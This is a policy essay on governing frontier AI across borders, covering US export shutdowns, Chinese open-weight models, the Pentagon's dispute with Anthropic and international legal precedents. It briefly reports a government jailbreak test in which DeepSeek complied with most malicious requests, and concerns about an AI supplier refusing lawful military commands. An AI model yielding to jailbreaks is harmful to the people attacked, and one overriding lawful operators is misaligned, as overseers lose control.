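Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of models. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models trained with the tests in mind.

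If some Chinese labs narrowed the gap with American models by distilling Claude, as Anthropic alleges, keeping a model from those labs might leave them further behind, but withholding it from hospitals and law firms would not have that effect.

American companies already use Chinese models by choice. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi. Businesses can run these models on American servers, so they don't have to depend on a Chinese company for access.

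OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch between models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that many developers can switch, but they don't establish that most of the market has, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and most people who use ChatGPT or Claude never go through it.

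The June 2026 shutdown should have been a good test of whether users would switch to rival models, but most of the public evidence is about sellers, not users. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The marketing probably was, but the models must have been well under way before the order, because leading models take a long time to train.

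Most Fable 5 users did not need a foreign replacement, since they could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its American competitors. But some customers struggled to switch. Legion LegalTech had reason to stress the damage because it was suing over the order, but a business that has tested its software with one model can't always move to another in 18 days.

A substitute may also be less safe than the model it replaces. In September 2025, American government testers at CAISI used a common jailbreak and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. CAISI's parent department has an interest in promoting American AI, and newer models may do better. Still, a country that cuts off foreign users from its companies' models could push them towards models with weaker safeguards and no lab watching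 for abuse.

### Would labs move abroad to escape strict rules?

A country's authority over a lab depends on the lab staying there. Companies threatened by regulation often warn that they will leave, but Lancieri and colleagues found that firms rarely move to avoid digital rules. In the 1990s, American encryption companies stayed in the country, but some moved the restricted work abroad. In 1999, RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption that programmers there had written, so RSA did not have to export it from the United States.

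An AI lab could try the same thing by having a foreign subsidiary train and sell a model, but this would be harder for a lab, mainly because of chips, capital and customers.

American export rules still apply to advanced chips abroad, so a lab could not escape them by moving a data centre to Malaysia. A lab that moved its headquarters to Singapore could also lose the licence exemption that the November 2026 rule gives American companies there.

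**Staff** are more mobile. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs were born abroad. Many could presumably work elsewhere. A rule that barred foreign staff from their own lab's models, as the June order did, would give them a much stronger reason to leave than a rule about testing or reporting would.

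Graylin and Rosenwasser put 2026 spending by the largest AI data centre companies, most of them American, at about $725 billion. A lab could raise money from abroad, but it would have trouble replacing the investors and cloud partners that now supply its computing power. American tax law also treats some companies that reincorporate abroad as American if their old shareholders still own most of them.

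**Customers** in the United States would keep a lab partly under American law wherever it went, because the US government could regulate sales to them as a host state. The US government would have much less authority over a model that the lab supplied only to other countries, which is the business that home-country rules are meant to reach.

The Manus case suggests that even a company that moves abroad may not escape its home country's control. Manus made a popular AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 sees the case as one of the main reasons for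 China's new controls, which require registration when a foreigner takes control of the owner of a listed technology.

Manus was a young company whose technology came from China, and few democracies would use their powers so bluntly. Still, the case suggests that moving a company's headquarters matters less than moving everything its home state can reach. An American lab would find that very difficult to do quickly. A modest duty to check police customers or keep records would be unlikely to make a lab move, but repeated bans on foreign access might. A lab would be more likely to respond to a moderate rule by setting up a small foreign subsidiary, so a statute would need to cover companies that an American lab controls.

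### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying models to foreigners can't keep the United States ahead. They note that Chinese labs closed much of the gap during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls helped them by forcing them to build cheaper models. But we can't tell from this how fast the gap would have narrowed if Chinese labs had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser also hold controls to a demanding standard, since a control that doesn't preserve a permanent lead can still prevent some harm.

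The value of the delay depends on what people can do with it. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and the makers need four months to fix them. If a foreign lab takes seven months to match the model, withholding it gives the makers enough time to finish, with three months to spare. If the lab takes only three months, many hospitals remain exposed to attackers for a month. Either way, keeping the model from foreigners after the repairs are finished has drawbacks and little further benefit.

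Defenders also need access to the model during the delay. Software makers and hospitals outside the United States would need it, or the results of using it, to repair their own systems. Anthropic followed this reasoning in its restricted release of Mythos 5, but the June order barred every foreign defender.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can no longer release the model in stages. So there is a good case for requiring a lab to test a model with dangerous new abilities and wait before publishing it, even if rivals will catch up within the year. The case is much weaker for a model that only matches what people can already download. A rule could make this distinction by comparing each new model with the best published one, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, instead of using a fixed parameter count.

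Delaying access to new models protects people much less from political repression than from cyberattacks. Hospitals can repair their software before the next model arrives, but protesters have no comparable way to prepare for a police force that ranks them by their posts and travel records. The police also don't need the newest model. They could download one that a lab published last year, run it on a few servers, and arrest the same people they would have arrested with a newer one.

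## Whose interests does home-country control serve, and how do other countries respond?

A home state that can stop its companies from serving abusive customers abroad may prefer not to. Israel has long had this power over spyware. The Israeli company NSO Group needs a defence ministry licence to export Pegasus, which takes over a target's phone. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used such licences to win diplomatic support from countries including Poland, Hungary and India. Forensic researchers found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists or opposition politicians in all three.

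Israel reportedly cut the list of countries that could buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37 in November 2021, but only after the United States put NSO on the Entity List. Israeli officials could already examine every customer before a sale, a power that no AI law provides, and they approved sales that served Israel's foreign policy.

### What the United States gains from AI sales

The US Commerce Department both promotes and restricts AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports foreign sales of packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, models and applications. The government can back these sales with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. Packages must comply with export controls, but the order doesn't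 mention human rights.

AI also helps the United States keep allies. Pax Silica is an American-led technology alliance that includes Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and, since February 2026, India. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alliance as an attempt to tie partners to American AI infrastructure before China can attract them.

Suppose the police force in the earlier example belonged to one of these partners. If Commerce stopped the lab from serving it, an American company would lose a customer and diplomats would have to explain the decision to a friendly government. Intelligence agencies might lose a useful source. The 200 people under arrest can't vote in American elections, and few officials in Washington would suffer if Commerce didn't intervene.

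Voters sometimes care about people abroad, as French legislators showed after the Rana Plaza collapse. But because China is a rival, the United States gave up less by limiting exports to police in Xinjiang than it would have by placing the same limits on a partner.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US government pressed the company to loosen limits it had set for itself. In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which extended the demand to other labs.

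Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might spy on or sabotage its systems. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

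Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic is the only American company ever to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

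People abroad hardly figured in the argument. The surveillance limit covered only Americans, and Anthropic's policy for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The weapons limit would have protected foreigners, who are the most likely targets of American weapons. But Anthropic defended it mainly by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for that use, a reason that might not apply to a better model.

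A promise to use a model only lawfully doesn't give foreigners much protection. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. American intelligence agencies can also lawfully collect a lot of information about foreigners abroad that they could not collect about Americans.

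### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She reasoned that Hegseth's threat to compel supply made little sense if he really thought the company might sabotage its model. Officials were also still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. She struck down the label under one of the statutes, along with the ban on contractors' dealings with the company and several agencies' orders to stop using Claude, but left the Department of War free to choose another supplier.

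On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

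The government has appealed against the California ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

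The government reasonably argues that it should decide how to fight a war. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer objects that a supplier built into military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". An army can't depend on software that might reject a command during a battle. That concern justifies switching suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but it doesn't justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for its payroll.

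Even if Anthropic wins both cases, other labs have seen that a refusal can put revenue at risk. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A lab is less likely to set limits on military or police customers if its own government treats such limits as disloyalty.

### Does a home state have a duty to people abroad?

Thayer wants the people who set the terms of war to be accountable to Americans. This does not settle what the United States owes to non-Americans affected by its companies' products.

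One argument for a duty to prevent harm abroad comes from a pollution dispute. Sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in ways that cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and it made Canada responsible for controlling the smelter. A data centre in Virginia also causes injury across a border when a foreign police force uses it to identify dissidents.

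The comparison is imperfect because nobody in Washington State had ordered the fumes, whereas the police ordered the ranking and their government allowed it. But the people on the list did not ask for it, and they can hardly turn to their own government for protection when it is arresting them. If the model runs on American servers, the United States may be the only state that can stop the service and is not already involved in the abuse.

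The UN Guiding Principles don't turn this argument into a general duty, but they set a higher standard for states that help a business. Under Principle 4, states should take extra steps to prevent abuses by companies that they own or substantially support, for instance through export credit agencies. A lab that sold its model abroad with a federal loan under the American AI Exports Program would be a good example of such a company. The extra steps include requiring due diligence where appropriate, and the government could make this a condition of the loan without relying on a new theory of extraterritorial duty.

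The Maastricht Principles, which a group of human rights experts adopted in 2011, go further. Under principles 24 and 25, if a company or its parent has its registered office or main place of business in a state, that state must regulate the company so that it does not impair people's rights abroad. This would make the United States responsible for regulating OpenAI and Anthropic. The principles mainly concern economic, social and cultural rights, though they don't exclude civil and political rights, so they fit the earlier example of wrongly refused disability benefits better than the example of the arrests.

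The principles have limited legal force. The experts presented them as a statement of existing law, but governments did not negotiate or sign them. The main treaty behind them is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United States signed in 1977 but has never ratified. An American court would be very unlikely to order Congress to regulate an AI lab based on the principles.

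### The objection that foreigners have no vote

Critics of home-country control object that it makes people live under rules they had no part in choosing. For example, if Congress required American labs to train their models not to give advice about abortion, a woman in Ireland could not get that advice from them either, even though Irish voters chose to legalise abortion in 2018 and she cannot vote in American elections.

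The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of relationship domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. A Danish hospital that relied on Fable 5 was in this position before 12 June 2026, perhaps without realising it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio expressed a similar worry when he told Fortune that no country should be able to use technology "to dominate the others". Elly Rostoum wrote for the think tank CEPA that the shutdown had shown allies that Washington could cut off AI "without meaningful recourse".

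This is a strong objection to the June order, which served American security and gave foreign users no say. It is much weaker against a rule that stops labs from helping foreign police persecute people. Such a rule would leave the foreign government free to make its own laws and use its own software. The people it protected may have little say in their own country's politics either, and might well welcome the rule.

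A home state could also reduce domination without giving up its power. It could publish the grounds on which it may cut off a customer, give notice except in an emergency, and let foreign customers challenge the decision before an independent court. Officials would then no longer be able to interfere at will, though foreigners would still have no vote.

### How other governments reacted to the shutdown

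European politicians mostly treated the June order as a warning about dependence. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). In Britain, MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

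The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. The EU had to ask the White House, rather than Anthropic, to restore access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

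Most of the large spending plans predate the shutdown. The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, came out on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission had not said exactly where the money would come from. The total covers chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI. It averages about $49 billion a year, while Meta alone plans to invest $125 billion in 2026.

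The package would also leave much European public business open to American suppliers. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called it "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

Around the time of the shutdown, British defence companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, announced plans to help design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists regional models such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Latam-GPT in Latin America. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT in February. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

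A country that builds on Qwen avoids the risk of an American shutdown and can keep running the version it has, but it depends on a Chinese company for improved versions. The restrictions reportedly helped AI developers outside the United States, particularly in Asia, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Nobody has shown how much of their growth came from the restrictions and how much from lower prices.

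The shutdown clearly changed the political argument more than it changed spending, at least in its first weeks. Even so, the United States has a reason to use this power rarely. Once a foreign hospital or ministry moves to a model it can run itself, Washington can no longer cut off its access or protect people from how it uses the model.

### Laws that forbid companies to obey foreign orders

A foreign government can try to resist an American order by passing a blocking statute, a law that makes it illegal for companies to comply. The EU adopted one in 1996, after Congress passed sanctions meant to stop foreign companies from doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU statute forbids European companies to comply with listed American laws without the Commission's permission, requires European courts to ignore foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their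 losses.

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with a list of foreign sanctions. In 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU added more American sanctions on Iran to that list. Many large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more. The German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Iran's Bank Melli. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a company could break the statute even if no American official had ordered it to act. But it also told the German court to weigh the losses the company might suffer if it kept the contracts.

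The EU's blocking statute would have done little for Europeans in June 2026. It covers sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not American export controls. Even if the EU extended it, European officials could not make engineers in San Francisco turn Fable 5 back on. They could fine a European subsidiary or a cloud company with data centres in the EU, which would then have to disobey either the EU or the American government. The statute would have more effect if the weights were already on servers that a European company ran.

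### The dispute that led to the CLOUD Act

Governments have had some success in settling conflicts over data. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the United States should ask Ireland for help under a treaty. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

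The act also lets the United States sign agreements that allow each country's police to send orders directly to the other's companies. The foreign government must meet standards on privacy and human rights, and may not target Americans. If an American order conflicts with the law of a country that has such an agreement, the company can use a special procedure to challenge it, but only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States.

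Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. In the British agreement's first two years, British authorities sent more than 20,000 requests to American companies, mostly to intercept messages as people sent them. American authorities sent about 60 to British companies. This imbalance is unsurprising because most of the big providers are American.

For AI, this kind of agreement could give host states the evidence they lack. British police investigating a fraud could ask an American lab for the suspect's prompts without waiting months for a treaty request, though they would still have to ask before the lab deleted its logs. Such an agreement works best when the host state wants to investigate. The government in the earlier police example would not ask for evidence against its own officers, and ideally it would not qualify for an agreement.

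### What host states can do with their own markets

A country can act alone by requiring a foreign AI company to meet certain conditions before serving people there. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy while keeping it available elsewhere. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer information about how it used people's data, and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

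The same authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone could still download the weights.

Host states have more control over the local businesses that use a model. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that even small countries can regulate these businesses, because the businesses have offices and staff in the country and are usually numerous, each with less power than a big platform. In the disability benefits example, the host government could order the contractor to have a person check every refusal. It would not need help from the lab or the lab's home state.

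Reaching the developer is harder. Hacker and colleagues suggest that countries work together through technical standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. AI Frontiers points to two other sources of pressure. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and labs are so short of computing power that they might accept conditions in return for European data centres.

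The United States can retaliate when other countries regulate its companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A home state can therefore use export controls to weaken host states' protections, in addition to failing to provide its own. A large market like the EU can resist this pressure better than Kenya or Chile.

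### What the Anti-Bribery Convention achieved

The strongest precedent for home states acting together concerns bribery. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and the companies complained for the next twenty years that their competitors faced no such law. Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. In 1997 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and several other states signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. It now has 46 parties, which must also help one another with evidence and cannot refuse by citing bank secrecy.

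Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids a home state to let its economic interests or its relations with another state influence an investigation. Britain tested this rule in 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into BAE's arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. But the other parties to the convention review each country's record, and their repeated criticism helped persuade Britain to pass a much stricter bribery law in 2010.

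By the end of 2018, 23 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had punished more than 600 people and about 200 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. The other 21 had punished no one. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. About a third of the cases in a 2014 OECD study began when a company reported itself, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty.

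Countries can punish foreign bribery together when they want to. Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States after a joint investigation. But little of the money from foreign bribery cases has reached the victim countries. A study for the World Bank and the UN covered settlements between 1999 and 2012 in which one country punished the bribery of another's officials. Of nearly $6 billion in penalties, about 3% went back to the countries whose officials had taken the bribes.

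The convention also depended heavily on the United States. In February 2025 Trump paused new American foreign bribery investigations for 180 days, saying the law put American companies at a disadvantage. Enforcement resumed in June under guidelines that favour cases where bribery has hurt American competitors or national security, which is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Prosecutors reportedly dropped about half their open cases. Britain, France and Switzerland had set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March. They can still prosecute many companies that do business in their countries, so the American pause weakened the system but did not end it.

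A similar treaty on AI could require each party to punish companies that knowingly help foreign officials commit listed abuses. It could make labs keep the relevant records, and let other parties criticise a government that protected its own companies. Labs would have less reason to complain about rivals in other member countries. But China never joined the bribery convention, and might stay out of an AI treaty too.

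The hardest part would be agreeing on the list. Nearly every country already forbids its own officials to take bribes, so a foreign prosecution usually enforces a rule that the host state claims to accept, but the police in the example acted within their own country's law. Governments might agree to cover torture, which almost all of them officially condemn, but many would refuse to sign a treaty that called the arrest of protest organisers an abuse.
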